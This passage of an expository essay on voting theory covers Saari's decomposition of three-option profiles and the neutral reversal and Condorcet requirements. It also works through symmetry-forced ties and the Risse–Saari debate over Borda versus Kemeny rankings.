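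| Pareto rule | No | No | No |
| First places minus last places, with four options | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row is the one that causes trouble for the claim that NRR and NCR lead to Borda.

### Removing triplets from Profile One

In Profile One (three ABC, two BAC, two BCA and two CAB), Kemeny ranks the options ABC and Borda ranks them BAC, so the two methods disagree only about the order of A and B.

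The profile contains two complete triplets of ABC, BCA and CAB. Removing both leaves one ABC ranking and two BAC rankings. Two of these three raters prefer B to A, and all three put C last, so Kemeny now ranks the options BAC. Borda gives B 5 points, A 4 and C none, so its ranking is still BAC and B's lead over A is still one point.

Removing the two triplets changes Kemeny's result from ABC to BAC. With all nine raters, ABC scores 17 agreements and BAC scores 16. Each triplet contributes five agreements to ABC but only four to BAC, so without the two triplets, ABC scores 7 and BAC scores 8.

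We can also add triplets instead of removing them.

| Change to Profile One | Raters | A over B | B over C | C over A | Condorcet winner | Kemeny | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two triplets removed | 3 | −1 | 3 | −3 | B | BAC | BAC |
| One removed | 6 | 0 | 4 | −2 | None | ABC and BAC tie | BAC |
| None | 9 | 1 | 5 | −1 | A | ABC | BAC |
| One added | 12 | 2 | 6 | 0 | None | ABC | BAC |
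| Two added | 15 | 3 | 7 | 1 | None (cycle) | ABC | BAC |

The Condorcet winner changes from B to A and then disappears, although the only raters added or removed belong to complete triplets. This is absurd if triplets are ties, but otherwise the added raters prefer A to B by two to one each time, and a method should reflect that preference. The table shows how much depends on NCR but gives no reason to accept it.

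### Saari's decomposition

Saari's theory explains this behaviour by dividing the profile into parts. A profile of three options consists of six numbers, one for each possible ranking. Each number can vary independently, so the space of profiles has six dimensions. Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, splits this space into four parts at right angles to each other.

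- The *kernel* has one dimension. It consists of equal numbers of all six rankings, and every method in the comparison treats it as a complete tie.
- The *basic* part has two dimensions. The basic pattern for A adds a rater to each ranking with A at the top and takes one away from each ranking with A at the bottom. On this part, all positional scoring rules and all pairwise majorities give the same ranking.
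- The *reversal* part also has two dimensions. The pattern for A adds a rater to each ranking with A at the top or bottom and takes two away from each ranking with A in the middle. It affects neither margins nor Borda score differences, but it does affect every other positional scoring rule.
- The *Condorcet* part has one dimension. It adds a rater to each ranking in one triplet and takes one away from each ranking in the opposite triplet. It shifts margins around a cycle and leaves every positional scoring rule unaffected.

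Negative numbers of raters only describe differences between profiles, and adding enough of the kernel makes every number positive. The basic patterns for A, B and C add up to zero, as do the three reversal patterns, so two of each kind are enough.

| Ranking | Kernel | Basic A | Basic B | Reversal A | Reversal B | Condorcet | Profile One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
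| ACB | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| CAB | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CBA | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| BCA | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BAC | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

With $K$, $B$, $R$ and $C$ for the four kinds of column, Profile One is

$$\tfrac{3}{2}K + \tfrac{2}{3}B_A + \tfrac{5}{6}B_B - \tfrac{1}{3}R_A - \tfrac{1}{6}R_B + \tfrac{5}{6}C.$$

For the ABC row, this gives $\tfrac32 + \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac56 = 3$, as it should.

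The basic part has a slightly larger coefficient for B than for A, and this is why Borda puts B first. On its own it would give B a margin of 2/3 over A. If $\gamma$ is the coefficient of the Condorcet part, the actual margins are

$$m(A,B) = -\tfrac{2}{3} + 2\gamma, \qquad m(A,C) = \tfrac{8}{3} - 2\gamma.$$

A is therefore the Condorcet winner only while $\gamma$ lies between 1/3 and 4/3. Profile One has $\gamma = 5/6$. Each complete triplet contributes 1/2, so removing one lowers $\gamma$ to 1/3, where A and B tie, and removing a second lowers it to −1/6. The least-squares split of the margins already gave the same −2/3 and the same cyclic part, $2\gamma = 5/3$. Saari's version adds the reversal part, which does not affect the margins.

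The reversal part of Profile One is small. The kernel and basic parts alone would give A, B and C plurality scores of 3.5, 4 and 1.5. The reversal part moves half a first-place vote from A to C, which produces the actual scores of 3, 4 and 2.

Saari also runs the method backwards to construct profiles on which voting methods disagree in a chosen way. He starts with $B_A + 2B_C$, on which every method ranks the options CAB. Adding $3R_B$ makes B the plurality winner without changing any pairwise margin. Subtracting $2C$ then makes A tie with both rivals in pairwise votes without changing any positional score. Adding $9K$ removes the negative numbers and gives a profile of 54 raters: 15 ACB, 12 CAB, 6 CBA, 9 BCA and 12 BAC. Borda ranks the options CAB, plurality ranks them BCA, and in pairwise votes C beats B and A ties with both.

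He concludes that all the disagreements between methods come from parts that ought to cancel, and that the Borda count is a practical way to remove them. Condorcet's supporters can accept all the algebra and still deny that the Condorcet part *ought* to cancel.

### What NRR and NCR leave with three options

Now suppose that a rule satisfies both requirements. There are three reversal pairs, which together cover three dimensions: the kernel and the reversal part. The two triplets cover two dimensions, the kernel and the Condorcet part. Both collections include the kernel, because all three reversal pairs together contain each ranking once, and so do the two triplets. Altogether they cover

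$$3 + 2 - 1 = 4$$

of the six dimensions. The two that remain are the basic part, and two numbers are enough to describe it: A's Borda lead over B and B's Borda lead over C. Reversal pairs and triplets never change these leads.

This also works for real profiles with whole numbers of raters. If two profiles have the same Borda score differences, adding and removing reversal pairs and triplets can turn one into the other. For example, Profile Two (four ABC, three BCA and two CAB) has the same Borda scores as the earlier cycle-free profile (five ABC, one BCA and three CBA). Removing two triplets from Profile Two leaves two ABC and one BCA. Removing three reversal pairs from the cycle-free profile leaves the same three raters. Any rule that satisfies NRR and NCR must therefore treat the two profiles alike.

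With three options, NRR and NCR imply that only differences in Borda score can affect the result, but they don't determine how. For example, both requirements allow a rule that ranks options from the lowest Borda score to the highest, a rule that declares every profile a tie, and a rule that puts A above B only if A leads by at least ten points.

Saari excludes such rules with further assumptions. In one version of his claim, he considers only positional methods (scoring rules) and concludes that Borda alone ignores everything except the basic part. In another, he considers methods that use pairwise tallies and assumes that they agree with the pairwise majorities on basic profiles. This assumption is mild, since pairwise majorities on a basic profile are always transitive and every familiar method follows them.

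For three options, that agreement is enough to guarantee the Borda ranking for every profile if we add *homogeneity*, the condition that replacing every rater with the same number of identical copies leaves the result unchanged. If we replace each rater with six copies, there is always a basic profile, with some of the kernel added, that has the same Borda score differences as the enlarged profile. NRR and NCR require the same result for both. That result is the Borda ranking because of the agreement on basic profiles, and by homogeneity it is also the result for the original raters.

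### The counterexample with four options

According to Risse, Saari argues that accepting both requirements commits us to Borda. A popular account quoted on a critic's web page, *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, likewise claims that Borda is the only choice for anyone who thinks both patterns should be ties. This is false with four options, even if we consider only positional scoring rules.

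NRR requires $w_1 + w_4 = w_2 + w_3$. Up to a change of scale, the sensible scoring rules that satisfy it have the form

$$(1, \; s, \; -s, \; -1), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

Borda is the case $s = 1/3$, but every other value of $s$ also satisfies NRR, and every scoring rule satisfies NCR. The simplest alternative is $s = 0$, with scores $(1, 0, 0, -1)$, which counts first places minus last places. Holliday and Pacuit call it the Positive/Negative rule and use it to show that a rule can satisfy NRR without depending only on margins.

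Three raters are enough to show the difference. Let their rankings be ABCD, CBAD and DBAC.

| Option | First places | Last places | First minus last | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The Positive/Negative rule chooses A. Borda chooses B, which is also the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival by two raters to one. So a rule can satisfy both of Saari's requirements and still not choose the option that Borda and Condorcet agree on.

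The number of dimensions shows how much room there is. Four options have 24 rankings. The 12 reversal pairs cover 12 dimensions and the six Condorcet 4-tuples cover six, with an overlap of three, since a 4-tuple together with the reverses of its rankings is also a set of reversal pairs. NRR and NCR therefore eliminate

$$12 + 6 - 3 = 15$$

dimensions, and nine remain. Borda score differences account for only three of these nine. Three options are a special case because there the basic part is all that's left. Saari (2000), in *Mathematical structure of voting paradoxes*, extends his theory to any number of options, but with more options the two requirements alone no longer do the work that they did with three.

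### Does NBR close the gap?

It does, apart from the question of how a rule uses the Borda scores. The Positive/Negative rule fails NBR on Risse's six rankings. A and C each get two first places and one last place, for a score of 1, while B and D each get one first place and two last places, for a score of −1. Adding these six raters can therefore change the result even though all their margins are zero.

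Under NBR, only the margins can matter. Four options have six margins. A Condorcet 4-tuple such as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC gives margins of 2 to A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, and zero to the other two comparisons. The possible 4-tuples produce three independent patterns of this kind. If NCR removes these three, three dimensions remain, and they are the Borda score differences. For $n$ options the count is

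$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} - \frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2} = n - 1,$$

which is always the number of independent Borda score differences. As before, homogeneity takes care of profiles that would need a fraction of an n-tuple.

The stronger claim is therefore that NBR, NCR and homogeneity together make the result depend only on Borda score differences, for any number of options. Getting the Borda count also requires assuming that higher scores are better. Saari's restriction to methods that use pairwise tallies has much the same effect as NBR, since it excludes the Positive/Negative rule from the start. Risse's comparison includes all three conditions, so the inference to Borda is sound there in this sense. Supporters of Kemeny can accept NBR, because their method satisfies it. Of the three conditions, only NCR divides them from Borda's supporters.

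### Young's route to Borda

In 1974, almost thirty years before Saari's article, Peyton Young had characterized the Borda count without assuming NCR. His theorem concerns rules that choose a set of winners, and it has four conditions:

- *Neutrality*: as before, but for sets of winners.
- *Faithfulness*: if there is only one rater, that rater's top option wins.
- *Cancellation*: if all margins are zero, all options win.
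- *Reinforcement*: if two separate groups have some winners in common, the combined group chooses exactly those common winners.

The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies all four of Young's conditions, whatever the number of options. Ding and colleagues mention later characterizations by Nitzan and Rubinstein and by Mihara, so other sets of conditions also characterize the Borda count.

Cancellation resembles NBR but is weaker by itself, because it applies only when a balanced set is the whole profile, not when the set joins other raters. Reinforcement extends it to that case. Because every option wins in the balanced set, the winners it shares with any other group are that group's winners, so adding the set changes nothing.

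NCR follows by a similar argument. In the triplet ABC, BCA and CAB, relabelling A as B, B as C and C as A only shuffles the rankings among the raters. Under Young's conditions the result depends only on margins, so the shuffle doesn't change it, and by neutrality all three options must tie for first. Reinforcement then implies that adding the triplet to any other group leaves that group's winners unchanged. Faithfulness excludes the rule that always declares a tie and the rule that picks the option with the lowest Borda score.

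Anyone who accepts Young's conditions must accept NCR, so a supporter of Kemeny has to reject one of those conditions. Profile One shows that it is reinforcement. Six of the nine raters make up the two triplets. For these six, Kemeny's best rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, so A, B and C all win. For the other three raters, only B wins. Reinforcement therefore requires B to win when the two groups are combined, but Kemeny chooses A.

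Kemeny satisfies a version of reinforcement for whole rankings. Agreement counts add up across groups, so if two groups share any best rankings, those are exactly the best rankings for the combined group. In Profile One the groups share none, because the six raters' best rankings do not include BAC, the only best ranking for the other three, so the ranking version does not constrain the result here. Young's argument counts against Kemeny only if a tie between ABC, BCA and CAB is also a tie between A, B and C.

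## When does symmetry alone force a tie?

Young's conditions have two consequences for the triplet of rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. If a profile contains only these three rankings, the options tie. If the triplet is part of a larger profile, removing it leaves the winners unchanged. The first consequence follows from anonymity and neutrality alone, which supporters of Borda and of Kemeny both accept, but the second requires further conditions.

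### The triplet on its own

Let $P$ be the triplet, and let $\sigma$ be the relabelling that turns A into B, B into C and C into A. It turns ABC into BCA, BCA into CAB, and CAB into ABC. The relabelled profile $\sigma P$ therefore contains the same three rankings as $P$, only from different raters. Anonymity gives the first of these equations and neutrality the second:

$$F(P) = F(\sigma P) = \sigma F(P).$$

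So the relabelling cannot change the result. Suppose the result is a single ranking, possibly with ties, and puts A above B. Then it must also put B above C, and C above A, which no transitive ranking can do. Putting B above A leads to the same contradiction in the other direction. A and B are therefore tied, and by the same relabelling so are B and C.

The proof needs transitivity. The relabelling also leaves the triplet's majority cycle unchanged, so a method that may return a cycle can return this one. The Kemeny rule avoids the conclusion by returning the set of rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which stays the same as a whole because the relabelling turns each ranking into another in the set. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote that, on cyclic profiles, a rule that returns only strict rankings must sometimes return several of them to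 stay anonymous and neutral, while a rule that allows ties can return a single ranking.

### Why the tie does not make the triplet removable

Anonymity and neutrality only relate the results of profiles with the same number of raters. Adding a triplet adds three raters, so neither condition restricts how the result can change. For example, a rule that uses the Borda count when the number of raters is even and plurality when it is odd satisfies both conditions.

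Unlike that silly rule, Split Cycle is a serious method, and it also satisfies one claim but not the other. It leaves A, B and C all undefeated in the triplet. In Profile One (three ABC, two BAC, two BCA, two CAB) it picks A, but removing the two triplets makes it pick B.

Concluding that a tied triplet can be removed requires a further principle about combining groups. One such principle is that if all options tie in one group of raters, adding that group to another leaves the other group's result unchanged. Young's theorem relies on reinforcement for this step. Condorcet's supporters can accept that the triplet is a tie but reject the principle needed to remove it.

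### The reversal pair

If two raters have the rankings ABC and CBA, swapping the names A and C turns each ranking into the other. The profile stays the same, so by the same argument as before, A and C must be level. The swap leaves B where it is, so anonymity and neutrality allow B to be above, below or level with the other two. Plurality puts B last, while a rule that ranks options only by how few last places they get puts B first.

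Reversal symmetry forces all three options to tie. Reversing both rankings gives the same two rankings again, so the collective ranking must be its own reverse. If B were above A and C, it would also have to be below them. The other two conditions do not imply reversal symmetry. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) points out that with three or more options, no renaming of raters and options has the same effect as reversing every ranking.

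How much anonymity and neutrality force depends on what the rule returns:

| What the rule returns | Triplet | Reversal pair |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking with ties | A, B and C level | A and C level, B anywhere |
| A set of winners | All three | B alone, A and C, or all three |
| A set of strict rankings | ABC, BCA and CAB all in or all out | ABC and CBA both in or both out |
| A lottery | 1/3 each | Equal chances for A and C |

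Symmetry is therefore a stronger reason to call the triplet a tie than to call the reversal pair one. But the case for removability is stronger for the reversal pair, since most margin-based methods ignore reversal pairs but not triplets.

Removability does imply a tie if the rule is anonymous and neutral. If such a rule satisfies the neutral reversal requirement, adding the other two reversal pairs to ABC and CBA does not change the result. The profile then contains each of the six rankings once. Every relabelling of the options leaves that profile the same, so all three options must be tied, and they must have been tied in the original pair too. The converse fails here too, because the Pareto rule, which counts only unanimous preferences, ties all three options in a reversal pair but violates the requirement.

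### Orbits

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) extends the argument to any contest with tied options, including chess tournaments and football leagues. The input consists of standings, which may contain ties, and further data such as ballots or match results. A *symmetry* of the input is a relabelling of the options that leaves both the standings and the further data unchanged. Two options belong to the same *orbit* if some symmetry turns one into the other. If all options start tied, the triplet has one orbit, {A, B, C}, and the reversal pair has two, {A, C} and {B}.

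(What Feys calls anonymity is neutrality in the terms used here, because it concerns the options. Anonymity between raters is already built into the voting example, which records only how many raters gave each ranking.)

Feys first proves that no neutral rule can return a strict ranking for every input if even one possible input has a symmetry $\sigma$ that maps some option $x$ to a different one. Neutrality requires $\sigma$ to leave the ranking of that input unchanged. If $x$ were above $\sigma(x)$, then $\sigma(x)$ would be above $\sigma(\sigma(x))$, and so on. Since there are finitely many options, the chain would eventually return to $x$ and put it above itself. The same argument rules out ranking $\sigma(x)$ above $x$.

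Feys shows that symmetric inputs exist in voting by using the profile with no votes. This is valid, but the tie comes from missing data, so it need not worry a committee that knows it will have five complete ballots. The theorem applies only if a symmetric input can occur. With complete ballots, that depends on the number of raters, even though Feys presents the theorem as sharper than older results that depend on this number.

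The second theorem concerns rules that sort options into groups whose members are still tied, rather than ranking them. Feys proposes two axioms: options in the same orbit must stay together, and options in different orbits must be separated. Only the partition into orbits satisfies both. The theorem is close to a definition, since the axioms already mention the orbits.

The first axiom is still stronger than neutrality, as Risse's balanced set shows: ABCD, CBAD, ADCB, DBCA, BDAC and CDAB. Its only symmetry, apart from the identity, swaps A with C and B with D at the same time, so the orbits are {A, C} and {B, D}. But a neutral rule could return the groups {A, B} and {C, D}, because the double swap only exchanges them. Feys gives an example with the same structure.

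Every method based on margins ties all four options in this set, but symmetry alone does not force this tie. The Positive/Negative rule, which scores each option by its first places minus its last places, is anonymous and neutral, yet it ranks A and C above B and D.

A profile can also have a majority cycle without any symmetry between the options. Profile Two (four ABC, three BCA, two CAB) has a majority cycle, but any relabelling of the options changes how many raters gave each ranking, so each option is in its own orbit. The Borda tie between A and B therefore comes from how the Borda count scores rankings, not from symmetry.

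By Feys's third theorem, any strict rule that keeps the members of each orbit next to each other has two parts. The first is the partition into orbits, which the input determines. The second is a *completion*, which orders the members within each orbit and orders orbits that are level in the standings. Feys describes the completion as arbitrary.

This is right for the order within an orbit but often wrong for the order between orbits. Orbits group options that are indistinguishable in the data, but they don't rank the groups. In one of Feys's examples, two raters give each of the rankings ABCD, BACD, ABDC and BADC, and the standings start with all four options level. The orbits are {A, B} and {C, D}. Feys counts eight possible strict rankings and considers none of them better justified than the others. Yet half of these rankings put C and D on top, even though all eight raters prefer both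 A and B to both C and D.

The theorem also excludes some common tie-breakers. If the Borda count ties all four options in Risse's balanced set and the tie is broken alphabetically, the result is ABCD, which splits the orbit containing A and C by placing B between them. Only eight of the 24 strict rankings keep both orbits together.

### When is a single winner possible?

With two raters, two options and the rankings AB and BA, no anonymous and neutral rule can choose a single winner. With other numbers it may be possible. Bubboloni and Gori credit the economist Hervé Moulin with the classic result from 1983. Call a rule *efficient* if it never chooses an option when every rater prefers some other option to it. For $N$ raters with complete strict rankings of $n$ options, an anonymous, neutral and efficient rule that always chooses one winner exists exactly when

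$$\gcd(N, n!) = 1.$$

This means that no whole number from 2 to $n$ divides the number of raters. In *Symmetric majority rules* (2018), Bubboloni and Gori report that, by their earlier theorem, an anonymous and neutral rule can always return a strict ranking exactly when this condition holds.

Five raters ranking three options meet the condition. Swapping two options changes every ranking, so a profile unchanged by the swap must consist of pairs of rankings, which requires an even number of raters. A profile unchanged by a rotation of all three options must consist of triplets, which requires a multiple of three. Five is neither even nor a multiple of three, so no profile with five raters has either symmetry, and symmetry doesn't force a tie. Three raters fail the condition because their rankings can form a triplet.

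*Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) reports another condition from Moulin, for rules that need not be efficient. Such a rule exists unless $n$ is a sum of divisors of $N$ that are greater than 1. With two raters and three options, a rule does exist, because three is not a sum of twos. But if the raters rank the options ABC and BAC, A and B are interchangeable, so the only possible single winner is C, which both raters put last. The version that requires efficiency is therefore more useful.

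Familiar methods can still tie with five raters. Suppose two raters rank the options ABC, and the other three rank them BCA, CAB and CBA respectively. Every option gets 5 Borda points. To break such ties, Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, proposes using the most popular ranking among those whose number of supporters no other ranking matches. Here that is ABC, so A wins. This method treats all raters and all options alike, but so would one that chose the bottom option of the same ranking. Anonymity and neutrality permit both methods, so they give no reason to prefer the first.

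Xia's 2022 paper shows that any anonymous and neutral rule that can produce several winners has a tie-breaking method that preserves both conditions at every profile where this is possible. It is possible when at least one of the tied winners stays in place under every symmetry of the profile. In the reversal pair ABC and CBA, plurality gives A and C as winners, and neither stays in place. Borda gives all three, and only B stays in place, so B has to be chosen. The drawback is that B would also win if both raters reversed their rankings. Bubboloni and Gori call this *reversal bias* and look for rules that avoid it.

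When ballots are incomplete, symmetry can often force a tie even if the divisibility condition holds. Seven raters and five options meet the condition, because no number from 2 to 5 divides 7. But suppose each rater names only a favourite, and A, B and C get one vote each while D and E get two each. Rotating A, B and C and swapping D and E moves every option but leaves the vote counts unchanged, so no single winner is possible. Xia proves that when raters may rank fewer than all the options, and there are five options or at least seven, such profiles exist for every sufficiently large number of raters. The theorem covers New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, which had 13 candidates and let voters rank up to five.

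### How likely is a forced tie?

These results show only that a troublesome profile exists. In the 2020 paper, Xia asks how often one would occur. In the model, an adversary chooses a probability distribution over rankings for each rater, from a set of distributions that all give every ranking at least some minimum probability. Each rater's ranking is then drawn independently. The number of options stays fixed while the number of raters grows.

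The probability that a profile rules out a single winner then falls to zero like a negative power of $N$ if the adversary can choose probabilities that are, on average, symmetric enough to move every option. Otherwise, it falls exponentially.

With three options, symmetry rules out a single winner only if ABC, BCA and CAB are equally common and ACB, CBA and BAC are equally common. If each of $N$ raters picks one of the six rankings at random, the probability of this falls like $1/N^2$, because the condition amounts to four equations and each contributes a factor of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The probability is 5.6% for three raters, 0.9% for nine and about 0.009% for 99.

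Cruder tie-breakers violate anonymity or neutrality more often, because they cause violations at ordinary ties as well as forced ones. For Borda and other scoring rules with a fixed order of options or an appointed tie-breaker, Xia shows that the worst-case probability of a violation can fall as slowly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The method based on the most popular ranking achieves at least $1/N^{3/2}$ with three options. With four options it achieves $1/N^6$, the best possible rate.

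The result depends on raters being independent, because raters who copy each other can produce exact ties much more often than the model predicts. It also covers only exact symmetry. Xia proves in the same paper that majority cycles may remain about as likely however many raters there are. Most large profiles with a cycle will resemble Profile Two, where symmetry alone does not force a tie.

### What to do with a forced tie

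When the profile does force a tie, anyone who needs a single winner has to give something up.

| Response | Result for ABC, BCA, CAB | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Report the tie | A, B and C level | A single winner |
| Draw lots | Each wins with probability 1/3 | A result fixed by the rankings |
| Appoint one rater as tie-breaker | That rater's first choice | Anonymity |
| Use a fixed order, such as the alphabet | A | Neutrality |
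| Gather more information | Depends on the information | Neither symmetry, but it may not help |

Reporting the tie keeps both symmetries and is the most informative answer, though it may only pass the decision to somebody else. Drawing lots also keeps both, in the sense that every option has the same chance before the draw, but the same rankings can produce a different winner next time.

Appointing a tie-breaker gives up only some anonymity. Bubboloni and Gori prove that if a committee has a president, there is always a rule that treats all other members alike, is fully neutral between the options and has reversal symmetry. Breaking ties by a fixed order favours the same options every time, which may be acceptable if one option is the status quo but is hard to defend if the order is alphabetical.

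More information can break the tie only if it breaks the symmetry. Suppose the three raters in the triplet also score the options, each giving 10 to their first choice, 9 to their second and 0 to their third. The scores show how strong the preferences are, but rotating the options still produces the same set of ballots, so the tie remains.

A fourth rater breaks the symmetry, since four is not a multiple of three. If this rater's ranking is ABC, Borda and Split Cycle both pick A. If it is ACB, Borda still picks A, with 5 points to C's 4 and B's 3, but Split Cycle leaves A and C tied because the fourth rater's preference for A over C cancels C's one-vote margin over A in the triplet.

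## Should rankings that form a cycle cancel out?

When the only rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, symmetry forces A, B and C to tie. Under the neutral Condorcet requirement (NCR), we can also remove these three raters from any larger group without changing the result. In Profile One (three ABC, two BAC, two BCA, two CAB), removing such trios changes the winner from A to B. Mathias Risse and Donald Saari argued about whether this removal is justified in a series of papers between 2001 and 2006.

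The exchange began when Risse (2001), in *Arrow's theorem, indeterminacy, and multiplicity reconsidered*, defended a form of majority rule that works for three or more options and gives the same results as the Kemeny rule. Saari replied in the same journal, *Ethics*, with his case for the neutral reversal requirement (NRR) and NCR. Risse (2003), in *Democracy and Social Choice*, answered that Saari's mathematics was sound but his reasoning from it was not, and developed this answer in his 2005 article. The exchange ended with Saari's *Which is better* (2006).

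### Each option holds each position once

Saari's reason for NCR is that a triplet puts each option first once, second once and last once, so no option has an advantage. Risse objects that this concerns fairness to the options, whereas Saari had asked which raters can leave without changing what the group wants. Risse offers a better version of the argument, which is that removing a triplet loses no information about how the options stand in the rankings.

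Removing a cyclic triplet shifts the margin on every pair, while removing a reversal pair leaves every margin unchanged. A triplet is therefore unbalanced across pairs, even though each alternative appears once in each position.

A set of rankings can put each option in each position once and still leave every pair of options tied. Risse's example is ABCD, BADC, DCBA and CDAB, which do not form a Condorcet 4-tuple. They are two reversal pairs, so a supporter of Kemeny can accept removing them, and the dispute is only about the circular pattern.

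Saari's reason for NCR also doesn't support NRR. In the reversal pair ABC and CBA, B is second twice, while A and C are each first once and last once. In both the triplet and the reversal pair, every option has the same average position. Anyone who thinks that only average position matters has a reason to remove both patterns, but ranking the options by average position is the same as using the Borda count.

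This supports Risse's main claim, that NCR is neutral only for someone who already wants to score options. Both NCR and NRR make sense if the aim is to find out how high each option stands, but only NRR makes sense if the aim is to find out how strongly the pairwise votes support each whole ranking. We can't choose between these aims by looking at the rankings alone. Saari may still be right that scoring options is the better aim, but he can't show this by calling NCR a neutral starting point.

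### Raters with cyclic preferences

Saari's second argument is that pairwise votes treat consistent raters as if they had cyclic preferences. Other groups of three raters produce the triplet's pairwise totals if we allow a *cyclic rater*, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Counting the triplet itself, there are five such groups:

| Raters | Number with cyclic preferences |
|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB | 0 |
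| ABC, CBA, one cyclic rater | 1 |
| BCA, ACB, one cyclic rater | 1 |
| CAB, BAC, one cyclic rater | 1 |
| Two cyclic raters, one with the opposite cycle | 3 |

In the second group, ABC and CBA cancel under NRR, leaving only the cyclic rater, so Saari thinks a cycle is the natural result for the group. The same reasoning applies to the last three groups, so a cycle is the natural result for four of the five groups, which is his figure of 80 per cent. He concludes that pairwise majority voting produces a cycle from the triplet because it responds to cyclic raters who do not exist.

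The 80 per cent is a share of possible groups, not a probability. If we tell the three raters apart, there are 27 ways to get these totals, and 21 of them (78 per cent) include a cyclic rater. Neither number measures how often real raters have cyclic preferences. If every rater has to submit a ranking, the share is zero.

Risse's reply rests on this last point. He accepts Saari's argument against plain pairwise majority voting, which can return a cycle. But the Kemeny rule always returns a ranking, and the choice between it and the Borda count is about how to combine rankings, so we already know that the raters are consistent. If some raters are not consistent, Risse says, the Borda count is undefined, so the case cannot count in its favour. Someone who worries about cyclic raters in practice can ask for rankings instead of pairwise votes, as Borda's supporters have to do anyway.

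In a note to his 2006 paper, Saari corrects the claim that the Borda count is undefined for raters with cyclic preferences. Borda scores need only the pairwise totals, so we can compute them for these raters, whose preferences cancel to a tie. He and Katri Sieberg had used this approach in work on engineering decisions, where cyclic data occur. Risse's suggestion of asking for rankings doesn't help once someone has collected only pairwise comparisons.

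But the correction also weakens Saari's own argument. A method that needs only these totals cannot distinguish the triplet from the group of ABC, CBA and a cyclic rater. Borda gives each option three points in both cases, although Saari thinks the second group should produce a cycle. Borda therefore makes no more use of the raters' consistency than Kemeny does. Saari can still argue that a tie suits the triplet better than a cycle, but Kemeny's supporters can agree, since their method also returns a tie, between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Saari wants the tie to be between options, so the dispute is again about whether to score options or rankings.

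### Do pairwise votes lose information?

Saari also argues that separate votes on pairs distort what people want. In one example, 800 voters decide how a school should cope with more students. Of the voters, 150 want larger classes with no raises and no new teachers, 300 want larger classes with raises, and 350 want new teachers and no raises. Separate votes reject raises by 500 to 300 and new teachers by 450 to 350, so the school adopts the plan that only 150 voters want.

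Risse replies that each vote describes only part of a policy. He completes the example by giving every voter a ranking of the three whole policies. With his numbers, raises beat new teachers by 410 to 390 and beat doing neither by 440 to 360, so the Kemeny rule ranks raises first. Risse thinks there is a good case that this result expresses the voters' will. The Borda count, however, ranks new teachers first, with 940 points to 850 for raises. Completing the example removes the absurd result, but the two methods disagree in the same way as in Profile One.

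In *Selecting a voting method*, Saari (2022) compares pairwise votes to departments that don't share what they know. Ten voters rank six candidates ABCDEF, ten rank them BCDEFA and ten rank them CDEFAB. The group first votes between D and E, and the winner of each vote then faces the next candidate, in the order C, B, A, F. F wins the last vote by 20 to 10, although all thirty voters prefer C, D and E to F. The Borda count elects C with 120 points, ahead of B and D with 90 each, A and E with 60 each, and F with 30.

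This is a good argument against voting through a list of candidates one at a time, which uses only five of the fifteen possible comparisons, but not against methods that use all fifteen. Kemeny's ranking is BCDEFA, which overrides only the majority for A over B, and Split Cycle leaves A, B and C undefeated. Neither method elects F. The real choice is between C, the Borda winner, and B, the Kemeny winner, and 20 of the 30 voters prefer B to C.

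### Several reasonable methods

Risse's *multiplicity thesis* is that more than one method can be reasonable in the same situation. He thinks that Borda and Kemeny both are, so he doesn't claim that Kemeny is the better method. Kemeny finds a kind of compromise by choosing the ranking with the smallest total distance from the raters' rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently. Borda instead maximizes support for individual options. Each method also has its own statistical defence, but none of these arguments gives a supporter of one method a reason to switch to the other.

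Risse accepts the uncomfortable consequence that some people who lose would have won under an equally reasonable method. In Profile One, the supporters of whichever option loses, A or B, can complain of this.

Risse also objects that critics usually declare a voting method refuted once they find that it gives a strange result or violates an attractive axiom. Risse thinks they must also ask whether the result looks wrong to someone who accepts the arguments for the method, and whether it outweighs those arguments.

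One of Saari's objections to Kemeny's method is that a single vote can decide whether an option is ranked first or last. Suppose that among 17,000 voters, A beats C by 600, while C beats B and B beats A by 200 each. Kemeny's method can break the cycle by overriding either of the two smaller majorities, so ACB and BAC tie for best. One extra voter with the ranking ACB puts B at the bottom, and one with BAC puts B at the top. Borda keeps B in the middle either way. Saari doubts that a method with such jumps is a way to find the right ranking. Risse answers that any majority decision can depend on one vote, and that Kemeny's method chooses between whole rankings, so a small change can replace one ranking with a very different one. People who want to score options will still dislike the jump, but they have already rejected Kemeny's aim.

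The thesis is weakest in its use of the word "reasonable". Risse welcomed an argument by Steven Brams and Remzi Sanver about approval voting, in which voters approve as many options as they like. Brams and Sanver showed that sincere approval votes can reproduce the results of nearly every other method, and inferred that those results are acceptable. Saari objects that the results sincere approval votes can produce may include an option that loses to every other option in pairwise votes. He is right that this test of acceptability excludes too little, but Risse's case for Borda and Kemeny doesn't depend on it, because he argues for each separately.

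### Maskin's weakened independence condition

More recently, Maskin (2024) reached the Borda rule without assuming NCR. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, he argues that Arrow's independence condition is stricter than necessary to prevent spoilers. In his example, 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes from Kasich.

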